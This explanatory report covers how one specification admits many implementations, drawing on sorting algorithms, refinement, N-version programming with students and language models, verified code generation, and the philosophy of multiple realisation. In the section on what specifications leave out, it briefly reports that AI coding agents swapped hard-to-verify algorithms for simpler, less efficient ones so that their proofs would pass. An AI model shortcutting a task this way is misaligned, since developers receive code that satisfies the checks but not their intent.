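# The space of possible artificial intelligences, and how one specification can have many implementations

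## What a specification, an implementation and a space of minds are

A specification states what a system must do. An implementation is a particular program, network or machine that someone builds to meet it. For example, a specification for sorting requires the output to be the input rearranged in order, and computer scientists have invented many procedures that meet it in quite different ways. Descriptions of artificial intelligence systems work the same way, though they are usually much vaguer. Many possible designs would fit "answers questions in ordinary language", and engineers have built only some of them. The space of possible AIs, or more broadly of possible minds, is the full set of designs, built and unbuilt.

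### Two ways to sort a list

*Insertion Sort*, a chapter in the Software Foundations series of online textbooks on computer-checked proof, gives an exact version of the sorting specification. A function is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list, its output is sorted and is a permutation of the input, meaning the same items in some order. Both conditions are necessary. A program that always returned an empty list would give sorted output, and a program that returned its input unchanged would give a permutation, but neither would sort the list. The definition does not restrict speed, memory use or the order of the steps.

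People often use insertion sort to arrange a hand of bridge, as Princeton University's *Elementary Sorts* notes. They take the cards one at a time and insert each into its place among those already in order. A computer finds that place by comparing the new item with the sorted ones, starting from the largest, until it reaches one that is no bigger. With eight items, the second needs one comparison, the third needs up to two, and the eighth needs up to seven. Insertion sort therefore needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 comparisons.

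Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the two sorted halves. To merge, it compares the front items of the two halves, moves the smaller one to the output, and repeats until one half runs out. According to Sedgewick and Wayne's lecture slides, *Mergesort*, a merge that produces n items takes at least n/2 comparisons and at most n − 1. Eight items require four merges into pairs (one comparison each), two merges into fours (up to three each) and one merge into eight (up to seven), for a total of at most 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 comparisons.

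These are maximum counts, and they do not rank the two methods on every list. Counting the comparisons on three particular lists gives this:

| Input | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 5 3 7 2 6 4 8 | 15 | 17 |
| 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 | 28 | 12 |

Insertion sort needs fewer comparisons than merge sort when the list is already nearly in order, and it can need fewer even on a list that requires merge sort's maximum. The difference between their worst cases is much larger on long lists. Insertion sort can need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is about 500 billion for a million items. OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists merge sort's maximum as n⌈log₂ n⌉ − 2^⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is 17 comparisons for eight items and about 19 million for a million.

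Still, the two methods satisfy the same specification. Siek (2024), in *Merge Sort with Leftovers, Correctly*, states that merge sort has the same specification as insertion sort. The final theorem in Software Foundations' *Merge Sort, With Specification and Proof of Correctness* applies the same definition to merge sort that the earlier chapter applied to insertion sort. For any list of whole numbers, only one arrangement satisfies that definition, so the two programs return identical output on every input. Programs that do this are functionally equivalent, even if they work differently inside. Someone who could see only the inputs and outputs, not the running time or memory use, could not tell which program was running.

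### What the terms mean

A specification sets the standard that the system it describes must meet. When a program and its specification disagree, the programmer corrects the program, whereas a forecaster whose model disagrees with the weather corrects the model. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Nicola Angius, Giuseppe Primiero and Raymond Turner, reports Turner's view that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". It adds that this is an idealisation. Engineers sometimes revise a specification, for instance when no affordable machine could meet it or when it misstates what the client wanted.

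An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing something. The computer scientist Donald Knuth required that each step be precisely defined and basic enough for a person to carry out with pencil and paper, and that the whole procedure finish after finitely many steps. An algorithm still leaves many details open. Sedgewick and Wayne's merge sort splits the list at its midpoint, while the version in Software Foundations deals the items alternately into two lists. Most people would call both merge sort. But computer scientists have not agreed on a general rule for when two programs run the same algorithm or, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, on exactly what an algorithm is. So any count of the algorithms that meet a specification depends partly on which programs the person counting treats as running the same algorithm.

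"Implementation" is also a relative term. Merge sort implements the sorting specification, and a Java program implements merge sort. The program in turn defines what the machine must do, so it is a specification for the layers below it. In this report, an implementation is a complete working system, or a design for one, considered relative to some specification.

Architecture means the parts of a system and how they connect, as distinct from anything the system has learned. A sorting network, for example, is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. According to Princeton University, the best network for eight inputs has 19 steps. Because the steps are the same for every list, an engineer can build the network directly as a circuit, with a component for each comparison and wires between them. The pattern of components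 and wires is its architecture. This circuit sorts only lists of eight items, while the two programs above sort lists of any length. On lists of eight, it is functionally equivalent to both programs, though it has no loop and the positions it compares don't depend on the results of earlier comparisons.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system, whether a brain or a computer, can be analysed at three levels. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to assess AI systems for consciousness, also uses sorting to explain them. The computational level is what the system does, such as sorting a list of names. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, such as merge sort. The implementation level is the physical form, such as Python code running on a laptop or a person with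 a stack of index cards.

Marr's "computational" level is close to what this report calls the specification, and his "implementation" level is only the physical part of what the report calls an implementation.

Chandaria and colleagues formalise the relation between the levels by treating each one as a set of possible states. One function, g, maps each physical state to the algorithmic state it realises. Another, h, maps each algorithmic state to the input-output behaviour it produces. Two physically identical systems must therefore run the same algorithm and compute the same thing. But both functions are many-to-one, so systems that compute the same thing may run different algorithms or be made of different materials.

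It is close to true by definition that one specification can have many implementations, because describing a system more coarsely groups together things that differ in detail. The definition doesn't settle how many members a group has or how much they differ, so researchers have to find that out case by case. It also doesn't show that every material can implement a given specification, and Chandaria and colleagues warn against that inference.

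### Neural networks and training

A programmer picks a sorting algorithm and writes it down, but most current AI systems come about differently. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, and passes the result on. Large networks have billions of weights or more.

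A very small network can sort two numbers, a and b. One unit receives them with weights 1 and −1, so its sum is a − b. It passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The next layer adds the unit's output to b to get the larger number, and subtracts that output from a to get the smaller. With a = 7 and b = 3, the unit gives 4, and the next layer gives 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 − 4 = 3. Nineteen copies of this network, arranged like the sorting network above, would sort eight numbers. With other weights, the same units and connections would compute something else, so architecture alone does not determine what a network does.

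In practice, a training program sets the weights rather than a person, usually starting from random values. The program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times.

A transformer is a neural-network architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, and most large language models use it. It handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, an operation called attention updates the network's numbers for one token using information from other tokens, and further weights determine which of those tokens count most. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then train it to be useful in conversation or at tasks.

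Marr's levels fit these systems awkwardly. The developers know the architecture, can read every weight, and can observe the behaviour on as many inputs as they like, but nobody wrote down the algorithm that the trained network follows. Researchers have to work it out afterwards, and for large models they have done so only in part. The top level is also less well defined than it was for sorting, because a set of training examples specifies what the network should do only in those cases.

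### A space of designs

A space here is a set of designs together with the ways in which they can vary. Each way of varying is a dimension, and a design's position is its value on each dimension. The two sorting methods lie on one such dimension, which is how many items a method sets aside at each stage. Insertion sort is in effect merge sort with a lopsided cut, since it sets one item aside, sorts the rest, and then merges the single item back in. Other methods in the same family set aside different numbers of items. For eight items, setting aside one at a time takes up to 28 comparisons, setting aside two at a time takes up to 19, and cutting in half takes up to 17. According to a formula in the OEIS entry, no way of cutting the list has a lower maximum than halving it.

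The family is easy to chart because someone has already chosen the dimension. If memory mattered more than comparisons, a chart might separate insertion sort, which can rearrange a list in place, from the usual merge sort, which needs room for a second copy. The sorting network is outside the family, and the chart would need another dimension to include it, for whether the sequence of comparisons depends on the data. Two designs that are close together on one chart may be far apart on another, and the dimensions people think of first may not be the ones that matter.

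For AI, the designs in question are minds. A mind here is any system that takes in information, learns and chooses actions, whether or not it is conscious. People and octopuses count, and so does a program that learns to play a game. A thermostat doesn't count, because it takes in information and acts on it but does not learn. A language model counts because it learns during training and chooses what to write or which tool to use, though it is a less obvious case because its weights usually stay fixed once people start using it. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, proposed in 1984 that researchers study the space of possible minds as a whole.

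Nobody can examine more than a few points in that space. An engineer who knew only insertion sort could safely conclude that any correct sorting program would turn 3 1 2 into 1 2 3, since the specification demands it. The engineer might also conclude that doubling the length of a list roughly quadruples the worst-case work for every sorting program, which is true of insertion sort but false of merge sort. More testing of insertion sort would not reveal the mistake. People who reason about future AI from today's systems are in a similar position, except that they have no exact specification and most of the language models they can study share one architecture. This leaves open what anyone can learn about other possible designs from the few that exist.

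## How one specification admits many programs

Computer scientists can say exactly what a specification for an ordinary program fixes and what it leaves open. They often write the specification as a relation between inputs and outputs, which contains the pair (x, y) if y is an acceptable output for the input x. They usually add a precondition, which defines the inputs the program has to handle. A program meets the specification if it halts on every input x that satisfies the precondition and gives an output y such that (x, y) is in the relation. On any other input it may do anything, including run forever.

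Suppose the task is to find a number in a list. The precondition is that the number occurs in the list, and the output must be a position where it occurs. For the list 4 7 4 9 and the number 4, positions 1 and 3 are both acceptable. If the number is 5 instead, the precondition fails, so a program that crashes on this input can still meet the specification.

Larger systems need a more general form of specification because their parts have to agree with each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs with machine-checked proofs, defines a specification as a predicate over implementations, meaning a condition that a complete set of functions either satisfies or doesn't. One example, for a bank ledger, requires that if an account does not exist, creating it and then reading its balance gives zero. This constrains three functions jointly (the ones that look for an account,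 create it and read its balance) but doesn't restrict how the ledger stores its data.

### Two sources of variety

A specification can admit many programs for two separate reasons. First, it may be loose, meaning that it permits several input-output behaviours. Second, many different programs can produce any one behaviour.

A function from two input bits to one output bit assigns 0 or 1 to each of four possible inputs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such functions. Suppose a specification requires an output of 0 for 00 and 1 for both 01 and 10. Two functions satisfy it, OR and XOR, which differ only on the input 11, where OR outputs 1 and XOR outputs 0.

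| a | b | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A truth table with n input bits has 2^n rows, and fixing the outputs of k rows leaves 2^(2^n − k) possible functions. Ten input bits give 1,024 rows, so a specification that fixes 1,000 of them still permits 2^24 functions, or about 17 million. A set of training examples also leaves some outputs unspecified, although training methods favour some of the remaining functions over others.

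Now suppose the specification does fix the fourth row, and the function is XOR. One program compares a and b and outputs 1 if they differ. Another adds them and takes the remainder after dividing by 2, and a third looks up the answer in a table with four entries. These programs are functionally equivalent. Anyone can make more by flipping the answer twice before returning it, or four times, or six, so even this tiny specification has infinitely many implementations. The count is not very informative, though, because most of them differ only in redundant steps like these.

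The input 11 distinguishes OR from XOR but, as with the sorting programs, no input distinguishes one XOR program from another.

### From specification to code

In 1971 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth described stepwise refinement, in which a programmer turns a specification into a program through a series of small decisions. Later researchers defined refinement precisely, saying that a new specification refines an old one if every program that meets the new one also meets the old one. A programmer may therefore accept more inputs or permit fewer outputs, as long as every input still has at least one permitted output.

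A programmer working from the specification for finding a number t in a list might first decide to return the earliest position where t occurs. For the number 4 in the list 4 7 4 9, this permits position 1 and rules out position 3, so the specification is no longer loose. The programmer might then decide to work from left to right, keeping a counter i such that t does not occur before position i. This property is an invariant, meaning that it holds every time round the loop. The code follows from these decisions. It sets i to 1, repeatedly adds 1 to i as long as the item at position i is not t, and then returns i.

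The invariant is also the core of the proof. It holds at the start, because no items come before position 1. If the item at position i is not t, then adding 1 to i keeps the invariant true. The loop must stop, because the precondition guarantees that t is in the list. When it stops, the item at position i is t and no earlier item is, as the refined specification requires.

Other decisions lead to different programs. A programmer who preferred the last position would scan from the right. Another might make a sorted copy of the list, with each item's original position noted beside it, and then use binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list that could contain t. Binary search stops at whichever copy of t it hits first, so this programmer never has to decide which position to return. All of these programs meet the original specification, even though the two scans give different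 answers on 4 7 4 9. Binary search on the unsorted list would not be a refinement, because it can fail on inputs that the program has to handle.

### Why no general check exists

Refinement produces a program and a proof together. Checking whether a finished program meets a specification is much harder. In a theorem published in 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. The theorem covers any property that depends only on the function a program computes, and not on features of its text such as length. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

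The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program m and input w, whether m eventually halts on w. Let S be a specification that requires an output for at least one input, and let q be a program that meets S. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program meets S. Given m and w, we can build a new program that first runs m on w, discards the result, and then runs q on its own input. If m halts on w, the new program gives the same outputs as q, so it meets S. If m never halts on w, the new program never halts either, so it does not meet S. Running the checker on the new program would therefore decide whether m halts on w, for any m and w, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

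The theorem rules out a single procedure that works on all programs. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, as with the loop above. The theorem also does not apply to a circuit that has two input bits and always gives an answer, since four tests are enough to check it. Engineers either test a program on some inputs, which can miss errors on the rest, or ask for a proof along with the program. A computer can check a finished proof even though no algorithm can always find one.

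Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for whether two programs are functionally equivalent, so no algorithm can sort every collection of programs into groups with the same behaviour.

### What specifications leave out

As with sorting, a specification that only relates inputs to outputs does not determine a program's running time or memory use. Ye and colleagues saw this when they asked AI coding agents to implement whole repositories and prove them correct. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved that these replacements met all 250 of the specifications involved, but when the same agents had to use the original algorithms, they proved only 201.

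Running time can also reveal secrets. Suppose a program checks a password of eight lower-case letters by comparing one letter at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. Its output is correct on every input. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, so an attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one by one, with at most 26 guesses for each and 208 in total. An attacker who learned only whether each guess was right could need 26^8, or about 209 billion. A program that always compares all eight letters is functionally equivalent but does not have this leak.

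Some changes to software leave the relation unchanged. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tried to write formal specifications for 266 real changes to Python projects, using preconditions and postconditions (which the result must satisfy). For 22 of the changes, such conditions could not distinguish the new code from the old. Most of these only renamed or moved code, but others altered internal data structures or side effects.

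Users may come to rely on what a specification leaves open. Hyrum's law, named after the Google software engineer Hyrum Wright, is his observation that once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each behaviour they can observe, even if the documentation doesn't guarantee it. In 2011, for example, Java 7 replaced the merge sort in its standard library with another sorting algorithm. Both algorithms need a consistent rule for comparing items to work correctly, but some programmers had supplied inconsistent rules. The old code silently tolerated these, while the new code could reject them with an error. If enough people depend on such accidental behaviour, only a close copy of the old implementation will satisfy them all, which in effect makes a loose specification much tighter.

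### Whether the two can be separated

In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued that a specification and its implementation have to develop together. First, the available technology may force a change in the specification. For example, a specification may put no limit on the depth of a stack, a store in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. If the programmer implements the stack as an array of fixed size, its depth will be limited, and the specification has to change to allow for that. Second, an implementation may give the designers ideas for additions. A programmer building the search command for a text editor may decide to use an existing pattern-matching routine. If the routine does more than the specification requires, the designers may add some of its features to the specification.

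This is a convincing description of how people work, but it concerns the order in which they make decisions, so one can accept it and still distinguish a specification from its implementation. When the designers add a limit to the stack, they replace one specification with another, and the array definitely meets the new one but not the old one. In 1986, David Parnas and Paul Clements similarly accepted that no real project moves in an orderly way from requirements to code, but recommended writing the documents as if it had. Berry and Wing (1984) compared writing a specification first with building a prototype first, and suggested that both may succeed mainly because the final program is the second careful pass through the problem.

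Part of Swartout and Balzer's argument still holds despite this reply. No physical machine has unlimited memory, so a specification that people write without considering implementation may have no implementations.

The philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner treats a specification as a standard of correctness, which helps explain why the distinction between specification and implementation holds up when people keep revising. For Turner, a specification differs from a description in how people use it, not in its form. The XOR table, for example, could describe a chip found in a drawer or be part of an order to a manufacturer. Only in the second case would a mismatch mean that the chip was wrong. The designers can adopt a different table later, but whatever they adopt has to be separate from the machine, because a machine could never malfunction if anything it did counted as correct.

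### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

None of this shows which of the permitted programs people actually write. The best-known evidence comes from a test of N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Several people or teams separately write programs from one specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

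For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (one is whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs for each input with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

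The programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But the failures coincided far more often than chance would explain. Let p₁, …, p₂₇ be the programs' failure rates. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of the chances that each program fails while the others succeed. The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. For the observed failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above that number, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

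Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities, so shared teaching does not easily explain them. They did not blame the specification either, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment.

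Programs written separately can still tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this with a mathematical model in 1985. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program independently has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs on average, and two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the one in a million given by multiplying their average failure rates.

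Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that several of the critics' statements about it were inaccurate. They had also warned that the result came from one problem and did not prove the method useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued more generally that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently. They found the other arguments for that assumption too weak as well.

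The experiment suggests that separately written programs are not a random sample of the programs a specification permits. They resemble each other in their mistakes, and probably in other ways that depend on what people find natural or difficult.

### Programs written by language models

N-version programming was always expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of producing many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. They asked 23 models, in five coding-agent systems, to each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on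 the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Using different programming languages did not remove the overlap. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of them failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but they fit inside a circle of radius 5.

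Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a smaller group of failures, where the specification didn't say how to compare an angle with a threshold and two reasonable methods gave different results because of rounding. It seems to fit the circle mistake less well, since that is an error in geometry.

Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, much of the difference comes from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting easily corrects one program's mistakes unless another program in the group shares them.

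Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered far more specifications in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They compared the programs using CodeBLEU, a score that combines similarity of wording, syntax and data flow. Pairs of C++ programs averaged 0.76 when the same model wrote both and 0.55 when different models did. Changing the prompt hardly affected the scores, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions.

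Programs that looked different still tended to fail on the same tests. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, chance alone would give them about F₁F₂/T failures in common. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary tests, and about 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five came from one model, that share was 24%. No combination of models was more reliable than the strongest model alone.

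Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict some of this correlation, because the chance formula treats all tests as equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately to reduce the effect, though difficulty surely varied within each group too. Their inspection of about 650 faulty programs suggests that shared reasoning also contributed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged within it.

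There are two reasons not to generalise too far from these numbers. The study did not include the largest models, and the stronger models it did include had more distinctive failures. It also left out six problems with loose specifications, where programs can give different outputs without any of them being wrong, because correctness was hard to judge.

### Proving that generated programs are correct

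Researchers have also asked language models to write proofs along with their programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 formal specifications in three languages that support machine-checked proofs. Models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. In DafnyBench, an easier test, models only have to add the missing proof hints to an existing program. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single-model score on DafnyBench rose from about 68% to 89%. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, then reached 92.7% with a system that repairs its proofs using feedback from the verifier.

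The best agent that Ye and colleagues tested, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of 43 repositories. The proofs it failed to complete tended to depend on invariants that several parts of a repository share.

Success also depends on which program the model tries to verify. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) had models write four programs for each of 73 tasks. The programs stored data in an array or a list, and used either recursion (a function calling itself) or loops. All passed tests before the verification stage. The table shows how many of the 73 programs in each group a verifier then accepted.

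| Data stored in | Recursion | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Array | 44 | 35 |
| List | 40 | 35 |

The verifier accepted at least one of the four programs for 49 tasks, and for 25 of those it did not accept all four. Yu and Martins suggest that recursive programs did better because many of the specifications were recursive too, so the proof could follow the same steps. A loop needs an invariant that summarises everything the program has done so far, and models often failed to find one. An unverified program could still be correct. In one case, the verifier accepted a program with no change to its code after Yu and Martins added some intermediate results to the proof by hand. So programs that do the same job can differ in whether they get proved correct.

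A proof shows only that a program meets its formal specification, which may not be what people wanted. The benchmark paper *Clever* (2025) criticised earlier benchmarks because their specifications often failed to capture the full intent. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined *Clever*'s own 161 tasks, each of which pairs an English description with a formal specification. It reported errors in 80 of the formal specifications, and the benchmark's developers accepted every finding. For another 13 tasks, the English description also supported a different but reasonable specification. On tasks with sound specifications, AI agents completed the whole process, including the proof, up to 96% of the time.

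A description in ordinary language allows more variety than a formal specification, because it can fit several formal specifications, each of which many programs can satisfy. The same is true of the written rules developers use to describe how AI models should behave.

Ma and colleagues measured how much this matters on 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote changes that passed the hidden tests for 85% of them. Auditors, also language models, then searched for inputs on which the model's change and the official fix behaved differently, and only 58% of tasks passed this second check. Some of those differences may be legitimate, because a bug report can allow behaviour that differs from the official fix. With a correct formal specification, the success rate on the hidden tests rose to 95%.

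When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without a specification. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the most common failure was to cover only part of the required behaviour. In one benchmark task, the program has to find the boundaries of a plot. The correct specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its sides. Without the second condition, a program that always drew a box far too large could still pass verification.

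## The same mental function in different mechanisms and materials

The programs compared so far ran on ordinary computers and had written specifications. Philosophers have asked a similar question about mental states such as pain and hunger, which nobody wrote a specification for. Can the same mental state occur in creatures whose brains are physically very different? If it can, philosophers say it has multiple realisations, meaning that different mechanisms or materials carry out the same function.

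### Putnam's octopus

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, just as temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) pointed out that every creature in pain, whether a mammal, a reptile or an octopus, must then have a brain in that state. The theory also requires that no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain has a brain in that state. The same must hold for hunger and every other mental state. The theory would therefore be false if mammals and octopuses shared even one mental state that had a different physical basis in each.

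Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a state, but he did not claim to have found one. He admitted that the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved nearly the same structure from different kinds of cells, so brains might conceivably have done the same. A defender of the theory could also define "either the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as one physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

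He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which he defined by its place in a table. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of each action. A turnstile has a simple table of this kind. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. The table defines the two states only by this behavior, so a turnstile with a steel bolt and one with an electromagnet can have the same two states.

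Putnam's case for this proposal is weaker than his case against brain states. We recognise hunger in animals by their behaviour, and he argued that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organisation than of similar physical details. This argument is reasonable but inconclusive. Insertion sort and merge sort produce the same output through quite different internal states, so octopuses and mammals might differ in functional organisation as well as in physical makeup.

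### From psychology to economics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than basic physics. His example was Gresham's law, the principle in economics that bad money drives out good. People have paid each other with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. Each payment is a physical event, and a physicist could in principle list them all. But the payments on the list would share no physical property that appears in any law of physics, and the list would leave out kinds of money that nobody has invented yet.

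Fodor accepted that every event is a physical event, but thought it very unlikely that every category in every science matches a category in physics. He concluded that these two claims are separate, though people often conflate them. Psychology could therefore have laws about hunger or memory that do not reduce to laws about neurons, even if everything that happens in the mind is something neurons do.

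Both arguments can be stated using the function g from the discussion of Marr's levels, which maps physical states to algorithmic states. For an algorithmic state a, g⁻¹(a) is the set of all physical states that g maps to a. If hunger is an algorithmic state, the brain-state theory requires g⁻¹(hunger) to be a single physical kind. Putnam expected it to contain at least two kinds, one in mammals and one in octopuses. Fodor's example of money shows how every member of a set can be physical even though the set is not a physical kind.

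### Many materials, but not any material

Multiple realisation requires only that more than one physical kind can perform the same mental function. The claim that any material will do, often called substrate independence, is much stronger. Fodor came close to it when he wrote, crediting Putnam, that "equivalent automata can be made out of practically anything". But multiple realisation does not establish the stronger claim, just as the existence of stone, steel and wooden bridges does not show that a bridge could be built from any material.

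The material limits which algorithms a system can run. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) places architecture between the algorithm and the hardware. An algorithm needs an architecture that can carry out its steps, and that architecture needs hardware that can support it. Jerry Fodor believed that thinking consists of digital operations on sentence-like symbols. Piccinini argues that brains cannot work this way, because neurons do not encode information digitally. Philosophers who still defend Fodor's view have to say what hardware would run it.

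Speed also limits which materials will work. An engineer could build the eight-item sorting network out of water pipes and valves. A change of pressure travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, while an electrical signal travels through a wire at more than 100 million metres per second. If the result had to arrive within a thousandth of a second, no path through the pipes could be longer than 1.5 metres. The water version might satisfy the specification for sorting but fail one that added this deadline.

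In 2022, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that thinking depends on its material, because all real information processing needs energy and the amount it needs depends on the material. This is a good argument against the claim that any material will do, but it doesn't refute multiple realisation, because two different materials might both be efficient enough. Chandaria and colleagues similarly treat dependence on material as a limit on which physical systems can realise a function.

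### Twenty million lobster circuits

Putnam's claim about octopuses was a guess about brains that nobody understood in detail. Neuroscientists know much more about the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells in lobsters and crabs that controls stomach muscles. Some of its cells produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used a simulation to find out how precisely the properties of the cells and connections must be set to produce this rhythm.

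Their model had three neurons, one for each group, and seven connections between them. They used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, for 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations. Four of the connections could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from zero (no connection) to strong enough to override almost everything else in the receiving cell, for 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of strengths. Prinz and colleagues simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

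About 4 million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of each rhythm, such as the lengths of the cycle and each burst, and compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages.

These circuits varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven connections took every strength that Prinz and colleagues had tried, including zero. The seventh connection, from the second neuron to the third, is weak in real animals, and it was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the tests went up to 100.

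Prinz and colleagues also applied a stricter standard. They picked three successful circuits (one fast, one medium and one slow) and looked for others that came within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and within each group most connections still varied over the whole range. The first neuron, which sets the pace, was more constrained because only some versions of it could produce a given speed.

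The parts of a circuit matter, but mostly in combination. Almost 98% of the circuits failed, and circuits with identical connections could produce very different rhythms if their neurons differed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason why so many still succeeded. A circuit has far more adjustable properties than its rhythm has features, so many different settings produce the same rhythm.

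In real animals, too, many of the properties that matter for the rhythm differ by a factor of two to six between individuals, according to *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018). Crabs keep the rhythm going through large changes in temperature or acidity, but under extreme conditions it breaks down in ways that reveal the differences between animals. Their circuits are equivalent under the conditions crabs usually meet, but not under all conditions.

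### How different two mechanisms have to be

Not everyone would count the lobster circuits as multiple realisation. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), complain that both sides of the debate have relied on common sense about what counts as "the same" and "different". Their test for multiple realisation requires two things that one science puts in the same category and another puts in different ones. The features that separate them in the second science must help explain how each does the job they share, and the difference must go beyond the ordinary variation among members of one kind.

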